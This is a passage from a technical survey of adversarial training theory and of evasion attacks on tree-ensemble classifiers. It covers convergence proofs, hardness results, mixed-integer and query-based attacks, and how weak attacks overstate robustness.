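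The same thing happens in the one-split tree when *u* = *v* = 0 and the attacker can reach both leaves. If the attack returns an input in the right-hand cell, the gradient is (0, 0.5) and the trainer lowers *v*. The attacker then switches to the left-hand cell, and the worst-case loss stays at 0.693. Lowering both leaf values would reduce the worst-case loss, so the trainer is not at a minimum.

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), computes several adversarial examples and combines their gradients. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the set of worst inputs can be infinite, so DDi samples a finite number of them and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the tree example, the two gradients are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Weighting them equally gives (0.25, 0.25), and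 a step in the opposite direction lowers both leaf values and therefore the worst-case loss.

The experimental case for DDi is limited. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales the values inside a network) trained more stably with DDi than with PGD, and their robustness rose faster early in training. PGD training of ReLU networks with batch normalisation still did better overall, which the researchers say current theory cannot explain. Cevher adds in slides that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The error in the corollary therefore leaves a gap in the proof, but it isn't known to make ordinary training fail.

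### Making the worst input unique

Sinha and colleagues avoid ties by replacing the fixed budget with their penalty of γ times the squared distance. If the loss is smooth in the input, its gradient changes by at most some constant *L* per unit of distance, so the loss cannot curve upwards more sharply than *L*. Subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature everywhere. Once γ exceeds *L*, this outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, and the attacker's objective is strongly concave, so it has only one maximum.

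This has several consequences. There is exactly one worst input, so Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary gradient. Gradient ascent reaches the peak quickly, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The peak also moves steadily as the trainer adjusts the weights, by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights, and so the penalised worst-case loss *F* is itself smooth. Ordinary results for stochastic gradient descent then apply. After *T* training steps,

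$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla F(\theta^t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8\,L_F\,\Delta}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2C^2}{\gamma-L}\,\eta$$

Here σ measures the noise from using random examples, *L<sub>F</sub>* is the smoothness constant of *F*, Δ bounds how far *F* starts above its lowest value, *C* limits how fast the gradient in the weights changes with the input, and η is the error allowed in each attack. Halving the square-root term takes four times as many steps. The last term comes from imperfect attacks and does not depend on *T*.

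The bound shows only that the average squared gradient becomes small, so training approaches points where *F* is nearly level, and these need not be the best robust models. The bound also gets worse as the attacker gets stronger, because lowering γ towards *L* shrinks γ − *L*, which enlarges both the attack term and *L<sub>F</sub>*. When γ is below *L*, the method has no guarantee, and Sinha and colleagues describe it there as a heuristic like the others. With the penalty they used on MNIST, the attacker's objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. The method did worse than competing heuristics against attackers with large budgets.

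The required penalty grows without limit as a sigmoid unit gets steeper and approaches a step function. For the unit from the previous section, 2σ(20(*x* − 0.5)) − 1, the logistic loss has a smoothness constant of about 44. With γ = 44, the penalised attack on the point at 0.45 has a single peak at about 0.509. Replacing the factor 20 with 200 makes the unit ten times steeper and multiplies the smoothness constant by a hundred, to about 4,400.

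For the step function itself, no finite penalty is large enough to make the penalized loss concave. A concave function is continuous everywhere inside its domain, but subtracting a continuous penalty from a loss that jumps leaves the jump in place.

The best attack may still be unique for a particular point. In the one-split tree, moving from 0.45 to the border at 0.5 raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.0025γ. The attacker's unique best choice is to cross if γ is below 400 and to stay at 0.45 if γ is above 400. At γ = 400 the two choices tie, and a tiny change in a leaf value can switch the best attack from one to the other. A large enough penalty removes such ties for every training point that isn't exactly on a border, but only by making every attacker leave its point unmoved, which turns adversarial training into ordinary training. With a smaller penalty, the worst input may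 be unique, but gradient ascent doesn't find it because the slope at 0.45 is still zero in the direction of the border.

This theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks either, because their loss has kinks in the input. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst penalised input of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and recommend smooth activations such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit, a smoothed version of the ReLU.

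### A score for attacks

Most adversarial training keeps the fixed budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, gave a convergence theorem for that setting, based on a score for how well an attack has solved the inner maximisation. They named the score the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC. For an attack that has reached *x̂* from the original input *x*, inside a box of half-width ε, it is

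$$c(\hat{x}) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \langle x'-\hat{x},\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle \hat{x}-x,\, g\rangle$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss at *x̂*. The score measures how much more loss the attacker could gain inside the box if the loss continued in a straight line from *x̂*. It is never negative, and zero is the best value. An attack scores zero either where the gradient vanishes or at the corner of the box towards which the gradient points.

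The theorem assumes that the gradients in the weights and in the input satisfy Lipschitz conditions, that the noise in the training gradients has bounded variance, and that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout each box, with some curvature μ. If every attack scores at most *s*, strong concavity guarantees that the attack is within √(*s*/μ) of the true worst input. The resulting bound has the same form as Sinha and colleagues', with one term that shrinks like 1/√*T* and a fixed term proportional to *s*/μ.

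The weak point of this theorem is its assumption that the loss is concave in the input. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues' analysis, but the concavity there comes from a penalty, which a fixed budget doesn't have. The assumption fails even for logistic regression, whose loss is convex in the input. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) avoid this problem for two-layer networks by having the attacker maximise the usual loss reflected about the origin. The reflection makes a convex loss concave and gives a lower bound on the number of errors. For linearly separable data, their guarantees cover both the PGD attack and training as a whole, with any network width and starting weights.

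The score works well as a diagnostic for neural networks. Wang and colleagues sorted adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 network into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower scores had higher loss and lower accuracy, in a roughly linear relationship. They also found that well-solved attacks matter late in training but can do harm early. Their training method therefore stops each attack once its score falls below a limit, which starts at 0.5 and drops to zero by epoch 100 of 120. On a large CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 48.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

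On a step function, the score is zero almost everywhere, because the gradient is. Compare the one-split tree with the gentler ReLU network of the previous section, both attacked at 0.45 with a budget of 0.1:

| Model | Input reached | Slope of the loss | FOSC | Loss still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 0.45 (start) | 3.78 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| ReLU network | 0.55 | 6.22 | 0 | 0 |
| One-split tree | 0.45 (start) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
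| One-split tree | 0.52 (random start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the ReLU network, the score falls to zero as the attack succeeds. On the tree it is zero for an attack that never moved and zero for one that happened to start in the harmful cell. Under Wang and colleagues' stopping rule, every attack on a tree would end at once with a perfect score. Putting that score into the convergence bound would remove the error term entirely and so appear to certify the training. The bound doesn't apply, because a loss that jumps is not concave, but someone monitoring only the score would see no sign of trouble. (The score can also mislead on a network, wherever the loss is flat.)

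### When the worst input jumps

Both convergence theorems require the worst input to move gradually as the weights change. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* identified this condition and works out when it holds. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the worst change under a straight-line (ℓ2) budget has length ε and points along θ or against it, depending on the label. Under the usual box budget, it moves each feature by ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight and the label. Suppose the weights change from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01). The worst input then moves by about 0.02ε under the ℓ2 budget, but by 2ε under the box budget, because the change to the second feature switches sign.

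For deeper networks, the same analysis shows that the worst input moves gradually if it lies inside the allowed region and the loss curves downwards around it in every direction. A similar result holds on the boundary under an ℓ2 budget, but the proof fails under a box budget because the box has corners. The condition is only local, so even where it holds, if the loss has several peaks, the attack can switch from one to another between updates and make the gradient jump.

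If the loss has downward curvature *c* at its peak, the smoothness constant of the worst-case loss contains a term proportional to 1/*c*. Robust training often aims to flatten the loss around each input, which makes *c* smaller and the outer minimisation less stable.

The worst input can also jump from one training example to the next. In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) assume a continuously differentiable loss and group inputs by the critical point their gradient paths lead to. The ideal attack varies smoothly within each group but can jump between groups. Their convergence rates concern the number of training examples, not training steps.

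In a tree, the worst input jumps between cells whenever two leaves tie for the highest loss, so the condition fails for leaf values. The proof also requires the gradient with respect to the parameters to vary gradually with the input. This fails too, because the gradient switches from one leaf's value to another's when the input crosses the border between their cells. These failures matter less for leaf values than this suggests, because the worst-case loss is still Lipschitz and convex in them.

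*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* recommends EntropySGD, a training method that replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with a kind of soft average over nearby settings. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised accuracy under PGD attack from 53.1% to 59.1%. The theorem behind it requires only a non-negative loss, so it still applies when the loss has jumps. In principle, one could average over a tree's thresholds in the same way and get a useful slope, but the theorem doesn't show how to compute the average for a model without gradients.

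### Kinks and subgradients

These theorems assume smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes only gradually, because then a short enough gradient step always lowers the loss. At a kink, even a very short subgradient step can raise the loss. If the loss is convex, though, a short enough step still moves the parameters closer to a minimizer, and convergence proofs for convex problems can rely on that instead.

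A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of any straight line or plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. For |θ| at zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the subgradients of the worst-case loss are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at all the worst inputs, as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) sets out. The gradient at whichever worst input the attack returns is therefore a subgradient.

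A step against a subgradient can raise the loss, as Latorre and colleagues' objection implies, but it still makes progress of another kind. Let θ\* be the best parameter setting, α the step size and *G* an upper limit on the length of the subgradients. Convexity gives

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 - 2\alpha\big(\varphi(\theta_t)-\varphi(\theta^*)\big) + \alpha^2G^2$$

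If the loss exceeds its minimum by more than α*G*²/2, the step brings the parameters closer to θ\*. Summing the inequality over *T* steps shows that, with a suitable step size, the best parameters visited have a loss within *RG*/√*T* of the minimum, where *R* is the starting distance from θ\*. If *R* and *G* are both 1, getting within 0.01 of the minimum takes at most 10,000 steps.

This argument requires the worst-case loss to be Lipschitz and convex in the parameters, but it assumes nothing about how the loss varies with the input. A tree's loss meets both requirements as a function of the leaf values, provided that some procedure finds the worst cell exactly. In the tied example, with *u* = *v* = 0 and a step size of 1, the first step lowers *v* to −0.5 but leaves the worst-case loss at 0.693. The attack then moves to the left-hand leaf, and the next step lowers *u* to −0.5 and the worst-case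 loss to 0.474. The method therefore zigzags, but it lowers the worst-case loss without DDi.

Linear models also benefit from convexity. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2025) formulates their adversarial training as a convex problem and develops solvers that handle large datasets and converge much faster than methods designed for deep networks.

The loss of a ReLU network is not convex in its weights, so the distance argument doesn't apply. Subgradient methods still converge on a broad class of Lipschitz functions with kinks, including ReLU networks, if the steps shrink and the weights stay bounded. They approach points where zero is one of the Clarke subgradients, the generalised slopes from the previous section. These points may be poor local solutions. The steps have to shrink because the function doesn't flatten out near a minimum at a kink. On |θ|,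 for example, a method with steps of 0.1 that starts at 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever.

Automatic differentiation software assigns one slope to each kink, and combining these slopes can give a wrong gradient. Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* subtracts one implementation of the ReLU from another. The difference is zero everywhere, but the computed slope at the kink is 1. These errors are a minor problem because they arise only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

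Some convergence proofs assume smoothness where the function has a kink. In *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021) pass their measure of attack success through a ReLU, then assume in the convergence proof that the result has a Lipschitz gradient. That assumption is false on the boundary between failed and successful attacks, wherever the measure crosses zero with a nonzero slope. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concede that ReLU and max-pooling layers violate the exact premises of Danskin's theorem, and appeal to results showing that very wide networks are nearly smooth.

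ReLU networks fare better than trees. Their kinks mean that theorems assuming smoothness don't apply, but their loss is still Lipschitz, and its slopes describe how it changes with both the input and the weights. In a tree, the slopes describe only how the loss changes with the leaf values.

### Smooth problems can be hard too

Lack of smoothness is not the main obstacle, because even models with smooth activations are not, in general, easy to train adversarially. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers objectives that are Lipschitz and smooth but neither convex for the minimising side nor concave for the maximising side. It shows that deciding whether such a problem has even an approximate min-max point is NP-hard.

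They then considered a more modest target, an approximate local min-max point, where neither side can gain much by a small move. Such points always exist if the approximation is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game. In the standard PPAD problem, the solver starts at one end of a path in an enormous graph made up of paths and loops, and must find another end. The graph is described by two small programs that compute each node's successor and predecessor. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a method that reliably finds one much faster than following the path, which may be exponentially long.

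This result did not cover adversarial training. Its proof needed joint constraints, under which each side's permitted moves depend on the other's current choice, whereas in adversarial training the box around each input stays the same whatever the weights are. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that joint constraints by themselves make the problem PPAD-hard, even for a bilinear objective, which is linear in each side's variables separately.

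In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed the gap by proving that finding approximate local min-max points of smooth functions is PPAD-hard even when each side chooses a point in its own fixed box. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved efficiently, no algorithm can find such points in time polynomial in the desired accuracy.

Earlier proofs used the joint constraint to keep the two sides' choices close together. Without it, rewarding one side for imitating the other does not work, because their objectives are opposite and the other side would try to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni construct a function that encodes a hard circuit problem and hide a second hard problem inside it. At any local min-max point, either the two sides' choices differ where the circuit requires it, which solves the circuit problem, or they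 coincide where they should not, which solves the hidden problem. An efficient method for finding these points would therefore solve at least one problem thought to be intractable.

Ordinary minimisation is easier because gradient descent keeps lowering the loss, which rules out endless loops. When one side descends while the other ascends, there may be no quantity that keeps falling, which is consistent with the tendency of these methods to cycle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses may fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

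The hardness results are consistent with Sinha and colleagues' theorem, which relies on a large penalty to make the attacker's side strongly concave. When that side is concave and the constraints are separate, several algorithms are known to converge in polynomial time. The hardness results concern worst-case functions, so they don't show that any particular network is hard to train. They do rule out a general theorem that smoothness alone makes adversarial training converge efficiently. Such a guarantee also needs concavity, which can come from a penalty, a small budget or a special model.

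### Sufficient but not necessary

The min-max objective in adversarial training doesn't require a continuous model, although these convergence proofs assume one. The proofs need the loss to be concave in the input so that gradient ascent finds the worst input, and smooth in the parameters so that a gradient step lowers the loss. A method that doesn't use one of these gradients doesn't need the corresponding assumption.

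In the one-split tree, for example, an exact search over the reachable cells gives a worst-case loss of 1.313 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.313 for a threshold of 0.56, so the trainer picks 0.56. The loss is discontinuous in both the input and the threshold, but this doesn't affect the result. With more candidates and training points, the same comparison still finds the best candidate on the list in finitely many steps, for any loss.

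Sinha and colleagues' theorem bounds the number of training steps by a formula that doesn't involve the number of cells or candidate models. Exhaustive comparison has no such bound, because both numbers can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. For trees, the practical question is therefore how to find the worst cell and choose the splits without enumerating every cell and candidate model.

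## Finding the worst input without gradients

The output of a tree ensemble can jump, but only at one of its finitely many thresholds. The thresholds on each feature divide its range into intervals, and together these intervals divide the input space into boxes. Moving an input within a box doesn't change the result of any split, so every tree stays at the same leaf and the output is constant. If an attacker tries one point within the budget from each box the budget reaches, the highest loss among those points is therefore the exact worst-case loss. Unlike the Lipschitz grid search, this search cannot miss a higher loss between its points, because the thresholds determine where the points go.

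### Counting cells

Take an ensemble of two trees with features *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0 and 1. The first tree outputs +2 if *x*₁ is below 0.3. Otherwise it outputs −2 if *x*₂ is below 0.5 and +1 if not. The second tree outputs −2.5 if *x*₂ is at least 0.7. Otherwise it outputs −1.5 if *x*₁ is below 0.6 and +1.5 if not. The sign of the sum is the predicted class. Each feature has two thresholds and therefore three intervals, which makes nine boxes:

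| Sum of the two trees | *x*₁ < 0.3 | 0.3 ≤ *x*₁ < 0.6 | *x*₁ ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ ≥ 0.7 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 ≤ *x*₂ < 0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| *x*₂ < 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Some neighbouring boxes share both leaves, so the nine boxes form only seven cells.

Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.4), its label is −1 and ε is 0.15. The attacker can reach four of the boxes, and the points (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5) each lie in a different one. The sums at these points are −3.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5. The last point is the worst input, and it raises the logistic loss from 0.03 to 2.58. Changing only one feature within the budget does not fool the model.

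The number of reachable boxes to check is the product, over all features, of one plus the number of thresholds within reach. With one reachable threshold per feature, two features give four boxes, ten give 1,024, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give about 10^236.

Counting combinations of leaves can give a much smaller number. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that *K* trees with at most *n* leaves each have at most *n*^*K* combinations, and many of those are impossible. In the example, the first tree's +2 requires *x*₁ below 0.3 and the second tree's +1.5 requires *x*₁ of at least 0.6, so no input receives both. Comparing leaves in pairs is enough to rule out impossible combinations, because the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, and if every two boxes in a collection overlap, they all share a common region.

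Chen and colleagues use this property to show that exact search takes time of order *n*^*K* or (2*Kn*)^*d*, whichever is smaller, where *d* is the number of features. The search is therefore manageable for a few trees with many features, or for many trees with a few features. For a single tree, the time is proportional to the tree's size, because the attacker measures the distance from the input to the box of each wrongly labelled leaf and picks the nearest.

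### Why large ensembles are hard to search

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that attacking a general tree ensemble is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves it in polynomial time. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about trees.

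A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*A* or not *B* or *C*". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Kantchelian and colleagues represent each variable by a feature, where a value above 0.5 means "true". They then build one small tree per clause, which tests the clause's variables one after another. The clause is false on exactly one path through its tree. For "*A* or not *B* or *C*", that is the path where *A* is false, *B* is true and *C* is false.

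If the formula has *m* clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has value −*m*, and all the other leaves have value +1. An assignment that satisfies every clause gives a total of *m*. If any clause is false, the total is at most (*m* − 1) − *m* = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding such an input would solve 3-SAT quickly.

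The trees in this proof are only three questions deep, so limiting the depth to three doesn't remove the difficulty. The difficulty comes from having to find one input that satisfies many trees. Ensembles of one-split trees can be checked exactly in polynomial time. The proof concerns the worst case, but Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles that boosting and random forests produce in practice may be easier to attack.

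### The attack as a mixed-integer program

Their exact attack hands the problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the ensemble with two groups of variables:

- A *predicate variable* for each distinct question in the ensemble, equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
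- A *leaf variable* for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input ends there and 0 otherwise.

Consistency constraints ensure that these variables represent a real input passing through the trees. For example, an input below 1 is also below 2, so a yes to "is it below 1?" requires a yes to "is it below 2?" Exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and it must match the answers along its path. Another constraint requires the weighted sum of the active leaves to have the wrong sign.

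The paper's worked example is a single tree with four leaves (the features and variables are renumbered here). The root tests whether *x*₁ < 2. If so, the next test is whether *x*₁ < 1, with leaf 1 for yes and leaf 2 for no. If not, the next test is whether *x*₂ < 1, with leaf 3 for yes and leaf 4 for no. Leaves 1 to 4 have the values −2, +1, −1 and +2. The input (0, 3) reaches leaf 1, which gives −2, so the attacker wants a total of at least zero.

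Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ stand for the answers to *x*₁ < 1, *x*₁ < 2 and *x*₂ < 1, and let *l*₁ to *l*₄ stand for the leaves. The program that changes the fewest features is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & 1 - p_1 + p_3\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1 \le p_2\\
& l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4 = 1\\
& l_1+l_2 = p_2 = 1-(l_3+l_4)\\
& l_1 \le p_1 \le 1-l_2\\
& l_3 \le p_3 \le 1-l_4\\
& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0
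\end{aligned}$$

The objective counts changed features. Leaving the interval *x*₁ < 1 sets *p*₁ to 0 and costs one change, and so does moving *x*₂ below 1, which sets *p*₃ to 1. To minimise the squared straight-line distance instead, the objective becomes 4 − *p*₁ − 3*p*₂ + 4*p*₃. The program is small enough to list every consistent set of answers:

| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ | Active leaf | Output | Features changed | Squared distance |
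|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | +2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 8 |

The cheapest way to change the prediction is to raise *x*₁ from 0 to 1, which reaches leaf 2. Raising it to 2 also changes only one feature, but at a greater distance. (A caption in the paper gives leaf 3 the value +1 instead of −1, which does not affect the answer.)

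Raising *x*₁ to exactly 1 is enough because the interval from 1 to 2 includes its lower end. *x*₂ has to drop from 3 to below 1 because its target interval excludes 1, which is the open-border problem described earlier. For such moves, Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. The distances in the table don't include this guard value.

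For the usual box budget, the program minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to each feature. The program can instead find the worst-case loss under the same constraints by capping the distance at ε and pushing the score as far as possible towards the wrong class. Other linear constraints can exclude impossible inputs. For example, a single equation can require exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be on.

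Kantchelian and colleagues used the attack on models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Test error was 0.25% for their boosted ensemble, 0.20% for their random forest and 0.25% for their neural network. On 100 digits that every model classified correctly, the two tree ensembles were among the easiest models to fool under every distance measure tested. The comparison somewhat favours the neural network, because the researchers attacked it with gradient descent and coordinate search, which may miss the nearest adversarial example, while the results for the trees are exact.

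### What exact search costs

The solver starts by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. It then fixes variables one at a time to 0 or 1 and discards any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the program took 0.012 seconds per example on a small breast-cancer model and an average of 68 minutes on a model for HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset. Leaving the variables fractional reduced the HIGGS time only to 50 minutes, and the resulting lower limit on the distance was only an eighth of the true value.

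Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) found in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that solving time grows exponentially, or as some large polynomial, with both tree depth and the number of trees. Checking the robust forests that were fastest to train took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. They also note that deciding whether any adversarial example exists within a fixed perturbation budget is potentially much easier than finding the nearest one.

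These times rule out exact search in most training loops. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, reject it for adversarial training because one example can take up to an hour. In another set of experiments, the average was 52 minutes per example. At that rate, a single pass over the 10.5 million training examples in HIGGS would take about a thousand years on the same machine. Hardening a model can make the search even slower. After Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble on adversarial examples in every round, the solver was still exploring new branches after a day.

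Reusing work from earlier searches makes later ones faster. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, observed that attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. On the two datasets they plot, fewer than 10% of the features appeared in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method holds the other features fixed, removes the branches that this makes unreachable, and searches the smaller ensemble under a short time limit. If that search fails, an adversarial example may still exist, so the method then searches the full ensemble. Their methods made searches 7.7 times faster on average, and up to 35 times.

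Research on counterfactual explanations addresses the same mathematical problem in order to explain a model's decisions, for example by telling a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several kinds of exact solver on ten datasets. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) preprocesses an ensemble once so that each later search is fast. This preprocessing suits a finished model with many users better than a training loop, where it would have to be repeated for every new version of the model.

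### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a fast approximate attack that tries to change few features. At each step, it makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, and it stops when the prediction flips. This form of coordinate descent needs no gradients because it compares whole intervals of feature values.

Testing each interval separately would require running the entire ensemble once per threshold. *Symbolic prediction* avoids this by sending a partly specified input down each tree. It follows every branch that the attacker could reach by changing at most one feature, and records which feature must change, to which interval, and how much the tree's output would change. Summing these records over all the trees gives the best single change. The method visits each node at most once, so for a model of size *s*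 the time grows like *s* log *s* instead of roughly *s* times the number of trees.

In the two-tree example, starting from (0.5, 0.4), moving *x*₁ below 0.3 raises the first tree's output by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Moving *x*₁ to 0.6 or *x*₂ to 0.5 raises the total by only 3. The attack therefore makes the first move, which raises the score from −3.5 to +0.5. This changes only one feature, the fewest possible, but moves it by slightly more than 0.2. Changing both features by 0.1 would also have worked, so an attack designed for one kind of budget, such as the number of features changed, can perform poorly under another, such as the largest change to any feature.

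The speed made training practical. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million adversarial examples this way while building a single model.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* starts from an input that already fools the model and moves it closer to the original input. The attack represents each input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the input reaches, one per tree. In each round it considers possible tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those that still fool the model, and moves to the one nearest the original input. It stops when no such change brings the input closer.

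Most attacks that work directly on inputs make small moves along the border between the two classes. On a tree ensemble, this border is made of flat faces and corners. To reach a corner closer to the original input, the attack may first have to move farther away, and a method that accepts only improvements will reject that move. Changing which leaf the input reaches can take the attack straight to the closer corner.

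The search stays small because the attack needs to consider changes to only some of the trees in each round. If the current adversarial example is as close to the original as its cell allows, the borders of a few leaves keep it there, and only changing one of those leaves can bring it closer. On an MNIST model with 400 trees, the attack examined about 368 neighbouring tuples per round and finished after about 159 rounds.

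On a standard boosted MNIST model with ten classes, the attack found adversarial examples that were on average 2.07 times as far from the original input as the exact minimum. It took 0.237 seconds, compared with 375 seconds to find the exact minimum. On the same model, SignOPT and HopSkipJump, two attacks that see only the predicted class, found examples at 13.9 and 8.4 times the minimum distance, respectively. Cube, a random search that moves a few features at a time to the edge of the perturbation budget, found examples at 4 times the minimum distance.

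The attack did even better on HIGGS, where it took 0.036 seconds instead of 52 minutes and its average distance matched the exact average to three decimal places. But this accuracy isn't guaranteed on a new model, because reaching a closer adversarial example may require changing the input's leaf in several trees at once.

### Measuring the distance to the border

The attacks on leaves require full knowledge of the trees. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) assumes the attacker can only submit inputs and see the predicted class. Even for a neural network, the predicted class changes in jumps as the input varies, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

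Their solution is to search over directions. For a direction θ, let *g*(θ) be the distance from the original input to the first misclassified point in that direction. The attacker finds it by stepping outwards until the class changes and then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the border. To lower *g*, the attacker adds a small random vector *u* to the direction, measures the distance again, and estimates the slope as

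$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

with β = 0.005. Cheng and colleagues average 20 such estimates per step.

This can work on trees because the distance to a flat face changes gradually with direction, even though the output is constant on either side of the face. In the two-tree example, the cell with the score +2.5 has its nearest corner to (0.5, 0.4) at (0.6, 0.5). A ray from (0.5, 0.4) at an angle φ below 45° to the *x*₁ axis enters the cell through its bottom face, at a distance of 0.1/sin φ. Between 45° and about 72°, it enters through the left face, at a distance of 0.1/cos φ. Both formulas are smooth, and the attack can follow them to the minimum of 0.141 at 45°, where *g* has a kink.

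Beyond 72° the ray misses the cell and meets no other misclassified point, so *g* jumps from 0.316 to infinity. The result also depends on the starting direction. An attack that starts left finds the cell below *x*₁ = 0.3 and settles at a distance of 0.2, because the directions between the two cells lead to no adversarial example.

Cheng and colleagues describe *g* as "usually continuous", and Chen and colleagues, who used the attack to test their robust trees, call it usually smooth within a local region. The convergence theorem needs stronger assumptions. If *g* has a Lipschitz gradient, the bound on the number of steps needed to reduce the average squared slope to δ² grows in proportion to *d*/δ², where *d* is the number of features. If *g* is only Lipschitz, the bound grows in proportion to *d*²/δ³. On a tree ensemble, kinks in *g* violate the first assumption and jumps violate both,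 so the theorem does not guarantee success. Even where the theorem applies, the attack may find a direction that is only locally best.

The experiments nevertheless showed that boosted trees are vulnerable. On HIGGS, the average straight-line distance was 0.346 after about 4,200 queries, 0.218 after 11,100 and 0.170 after 29,600. Stopping at 4,200 queries would therefore have made the model seem about twice as robust as it did after 29,600.

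### What a weak search does to a robustness claim

A non-exhaustive attack can fail even when the model isn't robust, so it can only overestimate robustness, sometimes by a large factor. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) measured this on security data by averaging a model's accuracy over perturbation budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

A boosted phishing detector had an accuracy of 0.981 on unaltered data. Its average accuracy was 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes by changing features slightly, so it looked almost perfectly robust. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, the average fell to 0.362. ZOO fails because small changes rarely cross a split threshold, so most of its estimated slopes are zero.

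Giving ZOO more steps did not expose the problem. In a separate test on the phishing data, average accuracy stayed at 0.920 whether the attack took 20 steps or 200. The attack had failed in the same way each time, although a result that stops changing with more steps normally suggests that the attack has found what there is to find. Attacks that avoid slopes can also miss damaging inputs. On a random forest for network traffic, average accuracy was 0.844 under HopSkipJump but only 0.184 under Square Attack.

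These figures come from single runs on at most 300 test examples for each tree model. The attacks were not restricted to combinations of features that a real web page or network connection could have, so they may overstate what a real attacker could do. But Square Attack does not check every possible input, so the true worst-case accuracy under the same budgets could be lower.

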